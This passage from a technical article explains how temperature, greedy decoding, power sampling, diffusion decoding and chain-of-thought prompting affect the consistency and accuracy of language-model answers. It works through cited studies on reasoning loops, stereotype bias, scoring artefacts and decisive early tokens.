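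Much smaller errors can also cause loops. In another experiment, the routes in the training examples took each of the five corridors equally often and returned to the start after each dead end. The network learned nearly equal probabilities but gave slightly too much to one or two corridors, usually the same ones on every visit. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable option, so it tended to repeat the same choice, and it succeeded in 44 per cent of mazes. Raising the temperature almost completely solved this problem. The network succeeded about 99 per cent of the time at every temperature above zero that Pipis and colleagues tried, and at temperature 1 its routes were as short as those in the training examples.

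The same mechanisms are harder to demonstrate in real reasoning models. Pipis and colleagues examined a problem about pairs of letters on which OpenThinker3-1.5B kept restating that each word was a pair in alphabetical order. They cut its reasoning just before the final loop, then sampled 50 continuations each from OpenThinker3-1.5B and its teacher model at temperature 0.7. GPT-5, used as a judge, found a key insight in 34 of the teacher's continuations and in one of OpenThinker3-1.5B's. This is consistent with the first maze, where the network gave too little probability to the moves that made progress, but the evidence comes from a single problem.

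Loops also occur at temperatures above zero. In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built LoopBench, a test of 700 tasks meant to provoke loops, such as calculating square roots to many digits and analysing logical paradoxes. Twelve open-weight reasoning models looped on 15 to 62 per cent of the tasks. Models accessed through vendors' interfaces, with default settings, looped on about 5 to 23 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both in reasoning mode, looped on about 5 per cent, and neither looped on the 2025 AIME problems. Because the tasks were chosen to cause trouble and the models date from 2025, the figures are a poor guide to how often people meet loops in ordinary use today.

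Some loops repeated digits and others repeated statements. Digit loops affected every kind of model and persisted at temperature 1. Statement loops occurred mostly in reasoning models, at rates of up to 45 per cent, compared with less than 3 per cent in open-weight models without reasoning training. They often followed a burst of words such as "But" and "Wait", and the reasoning became circular before the wording repeated exactly. Once a loop had begun, the model's uncertainty about the next token fell almost to zero, leaving hardly any probability on other tokens. Random sampling can therefore help a model avoid a loop, but it does much less to get the model out of one.

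Duan and colleagues found no significant link between looping and model size, which seems to contradict Pipis and colleagues. The results may differ partly because Pipis and colleagues compared models within a family. The DeepSeek-trained Qwen models show the same trend on LoopBench, with looping rates falling from 62 to 56 to 50 per cent as size increases from 7 to 32 billion parameters. But the three Qwen3 models all looped at about 30 per cent, and an 8-billion-parameter model from a later DeepSeek release looped at only 15 per cent. Training apparently matters more than size when models come from different families.

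### Temperature zero is one more configuration

Temperature zero removes the random draws from a test, but that doesn't make it a neutral setting that reveals the model's "real" answer. Greedy output is not always even the model's most probable text, as the two-token example showed.

Greedy decoding also hides every token except the most probable one. The refund agent described earlier looks up the order with probability 0.637 and denies the request with probability 0.019. At temperature zero it would look up the order every time, so a tester could conclude that it never denies a refund at this step. At temperature 1, about one customer in 53 would get a denial.

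Testing at temperature zero can also overstate how often a model fails in normal use. Someone who tests one of the DeepSeek-trained Qwen models this way will record many failures caused by loops, while a user who follows the developer's advice would see far fewer. But greedy scores are not always lower. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026), Qwen3-4B-Base solved 13.3 per cent of the 2025 AIME problems with greedy decoding and 9.6 per cent with sampling at temperature 0.6. The greedy figure is four problems out of 30 from one run, so the difference may be due to chance.

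Temperature zero is the right setting for testing a product that runs at temperature zero. For other products, it changes the configuration, so the results may not reflect how the product behaves in use. This applies especially to the current Claude and GPT-6 models that do not let customers choose greedy decoding. Greedy decoding also does not guarantee repeatable outputs, because of rounding differences on servers.

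### Sharpening whole texts instead of tokens

Low temperature concentrates probability on the top tokens one step at a time. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed concentrating it on the most probable whole texts instead. Their method, power sampling, raises the probability of each complete text *x* to a power *α* and rescales:

$$\pi(x) = \frac{p(x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{x'} p(x')^{\alpha}}$$

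A temperature of 0.25 also raises probabilities to the power 4, but separately for each token. The table compares the two methods on the earlier example, with figures in per cent. A1 and A2 are the texts that begin with A, and B1 and B2 are those that begin with B.

| Text | Original distribution | Token temperature 0.25 | Whole-text power 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 30 | 42 | 25 |
| A2 | 30 | 42 | 25 |
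| B1 | 36 | 16 | 51 |
| B2 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Low temperature makes the most probable text, B1, less likely than before. At the first step, A has weight 0.6⁴ and B has weight 0.4⁴, which strongly favours A even though its probability is split between two texts. Power sampling raises each text's probability to the fourth power before adding, so A has weight 0.30⁴ + 0.30⁴ and B has weight 0.36⁴ + 0.04⁴, which puts B slightly ahead. Temperature sampling always chooses A as the temperature approaches zero, while power sampling always chooses B1 as *α* grows.

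Nobody can compute the sum over all possible texts for a real model, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random position in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It then accepts or rejects the new version with a probability that depends mainly on how likely each version is under the model. It repeats the rewriting step ten times before moving on to the next block. On their mathematics test, the procedure generated about 8.8 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

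On MATH500, a set of competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 49.6 per cent with ordinary sampling and 74.8 per cent with power sampling, close to the 78.5 per cent it reached after reinforcement learning. But low-temperature sampling alone raised the score to 69.0 per cent, and it is the more useful baseline because it requires no extra computation. Across three models and three tests of mathematics, programming and science, power sampling beat low temperature by 1.5 to 14.7 points. *Power-SMC* (2026) later sampled from the same target distribution 7 to 40 times faster, and its accuracy matched or exceeded that of the original method in 13 of 16 comparisons.

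These results need not conflict with the evidence that highly probable texts are poor. Karan and Du found that a moderate power of 4 worked best, and they warn that the most probable text is not necessarily the best reasoning. Power sampling can still lead to repetition on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* applied it to Qwen3-4B-Base and found that accuracy was about the same as with greedy decoding on the 2025 AIME and slightly lower on 90 older problems. Across these problems, the share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 per cent, and the share with no final answer from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent.

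### Diffusion models and parallel decoding

Diffusion language models can fill in text in any order, not just from left to right. They start with a row of blanks, predict a token for every blank at once, fill in some of them and repeat, using the filled positions as additional input. The decoding strategy determines which blanks to fill at each step. Filling one at a time is slow, so developers often fill several together, but the model then chooses each token without taking into account the others chosen in the same step. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" both fit two neighbouring blanks, it may write "Los York".

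In *Understanding Evaluation Illusion in Diffusion Large Language Models*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects a model's sensitivity to its prompt. They ran LLaDA-8B-Instruct, an open-weight diffusion model, on the GSM8K word problems with eight prompt templates that differed only in individual words or characters. They compared filling one blank per step with filling the two or four blanks the model was most confident about, and with filling every blank for which its confidence exceeded a threshold.

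| Blanks filled per step | Average accuracy (%) | Gap between best and worst template (points) |
|---|---|---|
| One | 77.64 | 1.07 |
| All above 0.9 confidence | 77.62 | 1.37 |
| All above 0.8 confidence | 76.77 | 1.44 |
| Top two | 74.28 | 3.18 |
| Top four | 66.02 | 3.79 |

Filling four blanks at a time more than tripled the gap and lowered accuracy by over 11 points. The threshold rules worsened both much less, probably because they fill several blanks only when the model is confident about each one.

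Larger changes in wording affected scores more than the decoding rule did. Zhang and colleagues wrote another eight templates with the same meaning but different vocabulary and style. With threshold decoding, one scored 78.47 per cent and another 67.85. The weaker template scored 68.16 per cent even when the model filled one blank per step, so parallel decoding was not the main reason for its low score.

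This sensitivity can change which decoding method appears to be best. Zhang and colleagues ranked single-token decoding and six faster methods under each of six GSM8K templates. The average Kendall's tau between two rankings was 0.54, which means that roughly a quarter of method pairs swapped places from one template to another. Elastic-Cache, for example, beat single-token decoding by 0.46 points with one template and lost by 0.76 with another. Averaged over these templates and two from MATH500, all six faster methods scored lower than single-token decoding, by 0.08 to 3.73 points. A developer who tested only one template could easily report that a faster method loses no accuracy.

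For some diffusion models, the most probable text is not well defined. A left-to-right model gives each text a single probability, but a diffusion model can score the same text by filling in the blanks in many different orders, and the scores should agree. Yao (2026) tested this in *Decoding in Order-Agnostic Language Models* by using LLaDA-2.1-mini to score a fixed 128-token continuation in each of 1,000 web texts. The average log probability per token differed by up to 0.49 between orders. Over 128 tokens, a difference of 0.49 changes the probability by a factor of about 10^27, so which of two texts counts as more probable can depend on the order used.

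## How chain-of-thought prompting changes the spread of answers

A chain of thought changes the probabilities of the possible answers, while a decoding rule works on probabilities the model has already computed. Two runs that reason differently may reach different answers or the same one.

The two usual ways of prompting a chain of thought date from 2022. Wei and colleagues put worked examples in the prompt (few-shot chain of thought), and Kojima and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" (zero-shot chain of thought). Reasoning models now produce a chain of thought without either method.

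Chain-of-thought prompting helped with some tasks far more than others. *Token Signature* (Liu, Xu and Li, 2025) compared direct answers with zero-shot chain of thought on 14 sets of questions. With chain of thought, Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model, gained 64 percentage points on the GSM8K word problems but lost 13 on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that draw on general knowledge. Its gains were statistically significant on five of the 14 sets, and its losses were significant on three. The model is far behind current ones, so the sizes of these effects are mostly of historical interest.

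These figures are averages over many questions. An average can rise while individual answers become less predictable.

### A sum over reasoning paths

Let *x* be the question, *r* a reasoning path and *a* a final answer. The probability that a run ends in *a* is

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r)$$

Each term is the probability of one path multiplied by the probability of the answer *a* given that path. There are far too many paths to compute the sum, but each run of the model draws one path and then one answer, so the share of runs that end in *a* estimates the sum.

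Suppose a word problem contains an ambiguous phrase. The model reads it correctly in 70 per cent of its reasoning paths and misreads it in the other 30. The final answer is right 98 per cent of the time after a correct reading and 10 per cent of the time after a misreading. The overall chance of a right answer is 0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.10 = 0.716, or about 72 per cent.

Most of the variation in this example comes from the difference between the two readings. An outcome that is right with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), which here is 0.203. The difference between the readings contributes 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.98 − 0.10)² = 0.163 of this, or about 80 per cent. The rest comes from everything that happens after the reading.

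Different chains of thought can lead to the same answer. The final answers vary only to the extent that different chains favour different answers.

### Higher accuracy with lower consistency

In a hypothetical test of two questions, a model that answers directly always gets the first one right and gets the second right 20 per cent of the time. With a chain of thought, it gets the first right 95 per cent of the time and the second 70 per cent of the time.

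| | Direct answer (%) | Chain of thought (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Right, question 1 | 100 | 95 |
| Right, question 2 | 20 | 70 |
| Average accuracy | 60 | 82.5 |
| Ten right in a row, question 1 | 100 | 60 |
| Ten right in a row, question 2 | almost 0 | 3 |
| Two runs agree, question 1 | 100 | 90.5 |
| Two runs agree, question 2 | 68 | 58 |

For a single question, the chance that all *k* attempts succeed, written pass^k, is *p* to the power *k*. For question 1 with a chain of thought, pass^10 is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 per cent. Someone who relied on the model for questions like this one would now get one wrong answer in 20, up from none, even though the model's benchmark score rose by more than 22 points.

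The last two rows treat two runs as agreeing if both are right or both are wrong. The probability of that is

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} + 2\left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

which depends only on how far *p* is from 50 per cent. On question 2, the chain of thought moved *p* from 30 points below that midpoint to 20 points above it, so accuracy rose by 50 points and agreement still fell. If the chain of thought had raised *p* to 90 per cent, agreement would have risen to 82 per cent. Reasoning that solves a hard question only some of the time therefore tends to widen the spread of answers, while reasoning that solves it nearly every time narrows it.

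### Models trained to reason and models told to

The most informative evidence comes from *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026), a Google study designed mainly to test whether language models get facts wrong because they never stored them or because they fail to retrieve them. The researchers took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, used a language model to write several questions about each, and put the questions to 13 models with reasoning on and off, collecting eight responses to every question at temperature 1. For the Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and GPT-5 families, "on" meant the default reasoning mode that the developers had trained. GPT-4.1 and Gemma 3, a family of open-weight Google models, have no such mode, so the researchers prompted them for a chain of thought.

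Reasoning helped a good deal, which is surprising because questions like these need no working out. One of the paper's examples asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A possible explanation was that reasoning simply made the answers more varied, so a model that had given the same wrong answer eight times might then give the right one twice. But Calderon and colleagues point out that such variety can improve the chance of getting at least one right answer but cannot make a model right nearly every time.

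To separate the two effects, they took the number of right answers *k* out of eight and treated *k*/8 as the model's success rate on that question. They then calculated the chance that eight new responses would include at least a given share of right answers, and counted the question if this chance was above one half. For a share of one in eight, a single right answer is enough. For seven in eight, a question with six right answers fails, because at a success rate of 0.75 the chance of seven or more is only

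$$8 \times 0.75^7 \times 0.25 + 0.75^8 \approx 0.37$$

With seven right answers, the same calculation gives 0.74, so the question counts toward the measure. In practice, the measure is the number of questions a model got right at least seven times.

With reasoning, all 12 of the 13 models included in the comparison could answer more questions at least once. The number of questions they could answer reliably rose for Gemini 3 Pro and Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini, all of which had been trained to reason. It fell for the Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters, which were only prompted to reason. GPT-4.1, which was also prompted, improved modestly on both measures.

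The trained models seem to use reasoning to find facts they have already stored. To check what a model had stored, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage up to the missing name and asked it to continue, or ended the passage with a question. In the trained models, reasoning recovered 40 to 65 per cent of the facts that the model had stored but could not give directly, and less than 20 per cent of the facts it had not stored. If many different lines of reasoning lead to the same stored fact, they will produce the same answer. Reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers, may encourage this.

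Reasoning also made the answers depend less on whether a question followed or reversed the order of the original text. Without reasoning, GPT-5 recalled about 83 per cent of its stored facts when the question followed that order and 74 per cent when the question reversed it. With reasoning, the gap shrank to 2 percentage points.

Calderon and colleagues call the difference between models trained to reason and models prompted to reason "suggestive but not conclusive", because Gemma and Gemini also differ in size, data and other training. A cleaner test would train one copy of a base model to reason and only prompt another copy. The measure also ignores variation among wrong answers. A model would score zero whether it gave the same wrong answer eight times or eight different wrong answers.

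An older study reports that chain-of-thought prompting made answers less consistent, but its comparison also changed the decoding method. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025) gave 34 models multiple-choice questions in six different wordings. In a side experiment, they had the models write five chains of thought per question and took the most common answer. Only some of the models managed this reliably. Among those, accuracy typically rose by less than 3 per cent and consistency fell by about 7 per cent. The direct answers used for comparison came from greedy decoding, whereas producing five different chains of thought requires sampling. Some of the lost consistency may therefore come from the sampling rather than the reasoning.

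Some consistency is also not worth keeping, because a model that chooses the same option number every time is perfectly consistent but useless. Six of the 34 models had almost identical accuracies of 22 to 27 per cent on all six tests, as one would expect if they did this. One of the six, EuroLLM-1.7B, was among the three models that gained more than usual from a chain of thought.

### Questions without a right answer

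Chain-of-thought reasoning can make answers more alike even when a question has no right answer. In *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026) studied social bias with questions that give too little information to decide. In a simplified example, a school needs a mathematics teacher and the model must choose between Mary and James. The researchers ran ten open-weight models 25 times on each prompt, with the two options in both orders. They measured preference as the probability of choosing one kind of option minus the probability of choosing the other. Zero means no overall preference, and 1 means the model always chooses the same kind.

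In the gender tests, the models showed a stronger preference with a chain of thought in 47 of the 50 combinations of model and test. On StereoSet, a test built from stereotypical and anti-stereotypical sentences, the preference score for gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, rose from 0.00 to 0.65, which means that about 83 per cent of its answers matched the stereotype. When the researchers asked about one person at a time, such as whether a school should hire Mary, the chain of thought made little difference on most tests.

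Marcuzzi and colleagues then tried 54 prompt wordings on a smaller set of models and tests. The preferences varied less across wordings when the model reasoned first, especially in direct comparisons. A chain of thought therefore made the results both more stable and more biased, so a tester who looked only at stability would have called this an improvement.

A model can score zero because it has no preference or because it always picks option A, since the researchers present each pair in both orders and the two results cancel. A low score without a chain of thought may therefore reflect a habit of picking the first option as well as a lack of preference. The text of the reasoning is also inconclusive. Some outputs included a statement that the choice was random, so the researchers checked whether the model chose the same kind of option after they swapped the order. On StereoSet, gpt-oss-120b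 did so in about 82 per cent of these cases, compared with the 50 per cent expected from random choices. The researchers identified these outputs by searching for keywords, which is a rough method, but most of the models also showed clear preferences when explicitly instructed to answer at random.

Stories leave much more room for variety, and the evidence for any effect of reasoning is weak. D K and Hatzel (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Always Tell The Same Stories?*, generated stories from 44 prompts posted on Reddit. They trained a small language model to pick which of two stories had a narrative more similar to that of a third. When one of the two came from the same model as the third, the small model picked it 83.5 per cent of the time for Qwen3 without reasoning and 89.8 per cent with reasoning. Qwen3's stories were thus more similar with reasoning, while OLMo 3.1's were less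 similar.

D K and Hatzel switched reasoning on and off in one Qwen3 model but compared two separately trained versions of OLMo, so differences in training may explain the OLMo result. The judge agreed with human readers on 77 of 100 sampled comparisons, so differences of a few points are hard to interpret. The researchers reasonably conclude that any effect is mild and depends on the model family.

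Health questions have right answers, but those answers can be worded in many ways. *Semantic repeatability and reproducibility of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash* (Dalla Pria, Nelson and Ivanek, 2026) tested both models on 15 questions about bird flu, asking each model every question 30 times. The researchers also wrote five versions of every question, each with a different chain-of-thought instruction, such as thinking step by step or starting from a prior belief and updating it, and ran each version 30 times. A separate program converted every answer into a vector that represents its meaning. The researchers compared vectors by the cosine of the angle between them, rescaled so that 1 means the same direction and 0 the opposite.

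Answers to an identical question scored 0.932 for GPT-5 and 0.968 for Gemini 3 Flash. Across the five instructions, the scores were 0.962 for GPT-5 and 0.966 for Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers averaged the 30 vectors for each instruction before comparing instructions, and Dalla Pria and colleagues warn that this smooths out the differences between individual answers and may raise the score. GPT-5's higher score across instructions therefore does not necessarily mean that its answers varied less when the question changed than when it stayed the same.

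A rough calculation shows how much this matters. If single answers to one prompt have an average cosine of *s*, two separate averages of 30 such answers have a cosine of about

$$\frac{s}{s + (1-s)/30}$$

GPT-5's score of 0.932 corresponds to an *s* of 0.864, for which the formula gives 0.995, or 0.997 after rescaling. If the instructions had made no difference, the second score should therefore have been about 0.997. It was 0.962, which is evidence that the instructions changed the answers. If answers to one chain-of-thought instruction vary as much as answers to the plain question, two single answers under different instructions would score about 0.90 for GPT-5, compared with 0.93 for two answers to the same question. For Gemini 3 Flash, the figures are about 0.94 and 0.97.

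The experiment mostly shows what happens when a user tells a reasoning model how to reason. It doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because both models reason by default and probably did so on the plain questions too. Some of the instructions also changed the question slightly, for example by adding a request to compare possible routes of transmission.

These results disagree partly because they rest on different definitions of "the same answer." Two runs might both conclude that well-cooked poultry is safe to eat, one after discussing temperature and the other after discussing how the virus spreads. They would count as identical if scored only on the final yes or no, and as close if compared by meaning. If compared by text, they would differ from the first sentence onward. Because a chain of thought adds text, it nearly always makes whole outputs less alike, even where it makes the conclusions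 more alike.

The effect also depends on the task. On factual questions, trained models can converge on the stored fact, and in forced comparisons they seem to converge on a stereotype. A story prompt has no obvious answer to converge on, which may be why reasoning had so little effect there.

### Wording, answer format and scoring

A chain-of-thought instruction also changes where the answer appears in the output, and a scoring program that reads the wrong part of it will record a large change in ability that never happened. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, gave small open-weight models the same questions with five different prompts, one of which asked for step-by-step reasoning. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, they took the first character of the output as the answer. Five models averaged 80 per cent with the other four prompts and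 14 per cent with the chain-of-thought prompt, which is below the 25 per cent expected from guessing.

The models had mostly answered correctly, but their outputs began with words like "The" or "Let", and the scoring program marked them wrong before it reached the answer. Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same outputs in two ways. When they searched the text for phrases such as "the correct answer is", average accuracy rose to 76 per cent. When they added "Final answer:" to the end of each output and let the model write one more letter, restricted to A, B, C or D, it rose to 81 per cent. The chain-of-thought prompt had therefore changed average accuracy by about one point, whereas the original scoring had shown a loss of 65 points.

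Searching for phrases worked less well for Qwen-2.5-7B, which reached 71 per cent with that method and 90 per cent with the restricted letter. Some of its outputs became repetitive before the 256-token limit, which caused errors in the search. Testers can find and correct such errors later only if they save the full outputs, not just the scores.

This supports a common objection to studies of prompt sensitivity, that some of the sensitivity they measure comes from the scoring. Karmakar and Chatterjee left out the chain-of-thought prompt when they compared each model's best and worst accuracy across wordings, but scoring problems may still have affected one result. On SST-2, which asks whether a piece of text is positive or negative, the gap for a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was 92 points, so its worst accuracy was at most 8 per cent. Guessing scores about 50 per cent,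 and a model that had only become worse at judging the text would not fall so far below that. This model writes a chain of thought whether or not the prompt asks for one, so the scoring program probably failed to read many of its answers.

Other gaps in their results are harder to attribute to scoring. On ARC-Challenge, Gemma-3-4B's score varied by 37 points across the four remaining wordings, and Qwen-2.5-7B's varied by 5. Larger models did not consistently vary less, but the comparison covered only ten models, all under 8 billion parameters.

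The two larger studies of wording seem to disagree. Calderon and colleagues compared questions close to the Wikipedia text with more conversational versions, and found no significant effect of phrasing in 104 statistical tests covering every model with and without reasoning. Lunardi and colleagues, who tested direct answers, found that 15 to 30 per cent of questions received at least two different answers across the original wording and five paraphrases. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, 28 of the 34 models scored lower on the paraphrases than on the original.

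Differences in method probably account for much of this. Calderon and colleagues compared overall success rates, in which opposite changes cancel out, while Lunardi and colleagues counted every change of answer. Greedy decoding also magnifies small shifts. If a model gives one option a probability of 51 per cent and another 49, a rewording that moves two points from the first to the second will change its greedy answer every time. Under sampling at temperature 1, it would change each answer's share by only two points. Calderon and colleagues also had a language model grade the answers, so an unusual format was less likely to count as an error.

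### Reasoning that continues after it is switched off

Measuring the effect of reasoning requires a comparison without it, which is hard to obtain. *Thinking Inertia* (Lei, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and three sizes of Qwen3 with reasoning turned off, and Gemini 3 Flash with reasoning set to minimal. Two of the tests had yes-or-no answers, two were multiple choice and two were open-ended mathematics. GPT-5.5 then judged whether any text before the final answer contained a step of inference, such as a calculation or the elimination of an option. Five human readers agreed with its judgements 98.8 per cent of the time on average.

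The table gives the percentage of outputs that still contained visible reasoning. In the last column, the prompt also told the model to give the final answer without any reasoning.

| Type of question | Reasoning off (%) | Reasoning off, strict instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 5.2 | 0.1 |
| Multiple choice | 45.6 | 5.4 |
| Open-ended | 99.7 | 62.0 |

On open-ended mathematics, turning reasoning off had therefore mostly just moved the working into the ordinary answer. The strict instruction removed some of that working and lowered accuracy by about 15 points in the five models whose reasoning mode can be fully disabled.

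Part of the difference between the rows comes from the answer format. Lei and colleagues took multiple-choice questions with numerical answers and rewrote them in the other two formats for Qwen3-32B. With reasoning off, 87 per cent of the multiple-choice outputs contained visible reasoning, compared with 37 per cent when the model only had to classify a proposed answer as correct or incorrect, and 90 per cent when it had to produce the number. Accuracy was about 78 per cent in the first two formats and 53 per cent when the model had to produce the number. A tester who changes the answer format may therefore also change the amount of reasoning, even if the reasoning setting stays the same.

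When answers meant to be direct still contain reasoning, the effect of reasoning looks smaller than it is. Suppose reasoning raises accuracy on a multiple-choice test from 60 to 80 per cent, but 45.6 per cent of the "direct" answers contain reasoning that helps just as much. The direct answers will then score about 69 per cent, and the true gain of 20 points will look like 11. The same problem affects comparisons of consistency. On open-ended mathematics, nearly every "direct" answer contained some working, so such a test compares long reasoning with short reasoning.

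Lei and colleagues forced the answer to come first by starting the model's response with "The answer is" and an open answer box, then scored whatever it put in the box. For the four models they could test this way, accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 84 to 33 per cent. The loss of written working probably explains much of this drop, but some outputs left the box empty or never closed it, so the drop also includes formatting failures. The study can detect reasoning only in the visible text, so it would miss any useful computation that happens only within a model's layers.

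The problem is probably smaller for Calderon and colleagues' factual questions, because their prompts asked for concise answers and recalling a name takes fewer steps than solving an equation. Leftover reasoning would also tend to shrink the differences they found, and it could not easily explain why reasoning made some models more reliable and others less so.

A comparison like theirs is often impossible with the newest models, because neither Claude Fable 5.2 nor GPT-6 Astra lets users turn reasoning off. A tester can compare lower and higher effort settings, but that measures only the effect of additional reasoning, not how the model would have answered without any.

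## How one early token can change the conclusion

If someone asks a language model who the British head of state is, it may start by writing "The current year is". If the next token is 2021, the answer will probably be Queen Elizabeth, and if it is 2024, King Charles. The year becomes part of the input for every later token, so the model is unlikely to contradict it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* to show how much can depend on a single token.

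The divergence point of two outputs is the first token at which they differ. The difference can come from a random draw, or from a rounding error when two tokens are almost equally likely. Most divergence points don't affect the conclusion, so a tester needs a way to find the few that do.

### Next-token entropy

Entropy measures how open the choice of the next token is:

$$H = -\sum_{v} P(v \mid \text{input}) \, \log_2 P(v \mid \text{input})$$

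The refund agent described earlier had four options, with probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. They contribute 0.41, 0.47, 0.40 and 0.11 bits to the entropy, which totals 1.39 bits. Four equally likely options would give 2 bits, and two would give 1 bit. If one token has a probability of 0.99 and another has 0.01, the entropy is only 0.08 bits.

At most positions in a chain of thought, the earlier text largely determines the next token. The model may be finishing a word, closing a bracket or copying a number from the line above. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) found that only a minority of tokens had high entropy, and that these were often connecting words such as "wait", "however" and "thus". *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) found that the 60 per cent of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost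 nothing to total entropy.

A few uncertain tokens are enough to make two sampled texts differ. Suppose one token in five is an even choice between two words and the rest are certain. The first 50 tokens then include 10 such choices, so the chance that two runs match throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or about 1 in 1,000.

A position can have high entropy and still have little effect on the conclusion. If a model is equally likely to write "so", "thus" or "therefore", the entropy at that position is 1.58 bits, but the same calculation may follow all three. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives the example of "company" and "company's", a choice that can have high entropy but makes almost no difference to the meaning. In *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025), most of the tokens that expressed a plan had high entropy, but fewer than 10 per cent of high-entropy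 tokens expressed a plan. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?* (2026) explains that entropy combines three separate choices, and that the choice of a connecting word can be very uncertain when the content that follows is already settled.

Low entropy can also be misleading. A token with a 1 per cent chance adds very little to the entropy, yet it could lead to a different answer. Entropy describes only the next token, so to learn how that token affects the answer, a researcher has to continue the text and look at the answers.

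### Resampling from every position

Bigelow and colleagues tested how single tokens change the final answer of GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. They first generated one answer with greedy decoding. At each position in it, they listed up to ten tokens with a probability of at least 5 per cent. They added each token to the text before that position and sampled 30 continuations. A second model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, extracted the final answer from each continuation. They then weighted the answers by their probabilities to get the distribution of final answers at that position.

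Suppose one token has a probability of 0.7 and leads to answer X 90 per cent of the time, while another has a probability of 0.3 and leads to X 10 per cent of the time. Before the model picks a token, the chance of X is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66. Afterwards it is either 0.9 or 0.1. If both tokens led to X 66 per cent of the time, the entropy of the token choice would be the same, but the choice would not change the chance of X.

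For one question in the study, the model had to identify an American actress born on June 19, 1972. The right answer, Robin Tunney, was the most likely conclusion until token 34, where the base path named Mia Sara, who was born on June 19, 1967. From then on, nearly every continuation ended with Mia Sara. The model's estimated confidence in its answer would have been about 40 per cent at the first token and about 100 per cent at the last.

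Some of the decisive tokens looked trivial. In a word problem about electricity, the most likely answer was $3,528 if the model wrote an opening bracket after "weekly consumption" and $504 if it wrote "by" instead. Both answers were wrong, although the right one, 21, had been the most likely at the start.

The study covered 30 questions from each of seven tasks and used about a million tokens per question. The second column of the table gives the share of questions where a statistical test found at least one abrupt change in the distribution of answers. The third gives the average chance that the model finishes the text without drawing a token that leads to answers very different from those of the base path.

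| Task | Abrupt change (% of questions) | Chance of no major shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CoinFlip (following a coin through several flips) | 0 | 20 |
| LastLetter (joining the last letters of four names) | 63 | 30 |
| AQuA (mathematics, multiple choice) | 30 | 33 |
| GSM8K (mathematics, open answer) | 27 | 18 |
| MMLU (knowledge, multiple choice) | 43 | 13 |
| HotpotQA (knowledge, several steps) | 32 | 26 |
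| StoryCloze (stories with two possible endings) | 7 | 27 |

The figures in the last column are low because small risks add up over many tokens, as the risk of drawing a bad token does. This can happen without any abrupt change, as in CoinFlip.

Thirty continuations give only a rough estimate. If the true share of an answer is 50 per cent, a sample of 30 has a standard error of 9 percentage points, so the measured share varies from token to token even where the true share stays the same. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with 200 continuations per token, and on two of them with 1,000. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size, but resampled the DeepSeek model at every sentence instead of every token.

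With this many samples, the distribution of answers was flat or drifted slowly at most positions, and much of the earlier jumpiness was sampling noise. A few sharp changes remained. In 21 questions, the distribution shifted by at least 20 points from one position to the next. Sampling only some positions saves money, but testing every sixteenth token missed most of the sharp changes. The 2024 study was right that single tokens can be decisive, but it probably exaggerated how chaotic text generation is.

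### Influential sentences

Resampling every token in a long chain of thought takes too much compute, so in *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) worked with sentences instead. They chose ten competition problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. The solutions averaged 144 sentences.

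For each sentence, the researchers compared the final answers from 100 continuations that kept it with those from 100 in which the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They left out cases where the new sentence meant much the same as the original, since these show little about the original's effect. Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work changed the answers more than sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations.

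Earlier studies often stopped the model partway through its reasoning and forced it to answer. By that measure, calculations matter most, because the model can't give the right number before working it out. But an earlier plan may have made the calculation almost inevitable, and resampling measures the plan's influence on it.

One problem asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model began by counting four binary digits for each of the five base-16 digits, which gives 20. This is wrong because the first 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits. The chance of a right answer fell steadily over sentences 6 to 12. Sentence 13 introduced a plan to convert the number to decimal, and the chance rose sharply. The decimal value is 419,430, which lies between 2¹⁸ and 2¹⁹, so the answer is 19. Forcing an answer at sentence 13 would not have shown the sentence's importance,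 because the model had not yet done the conversion.

The ten problems were chosen because the model's answers to them varied. On a problem that a model always solves, no sentence in the reasoning would count as important by this measure, not even a brilliant step, because the model would reach the answer without it.

### Influential words

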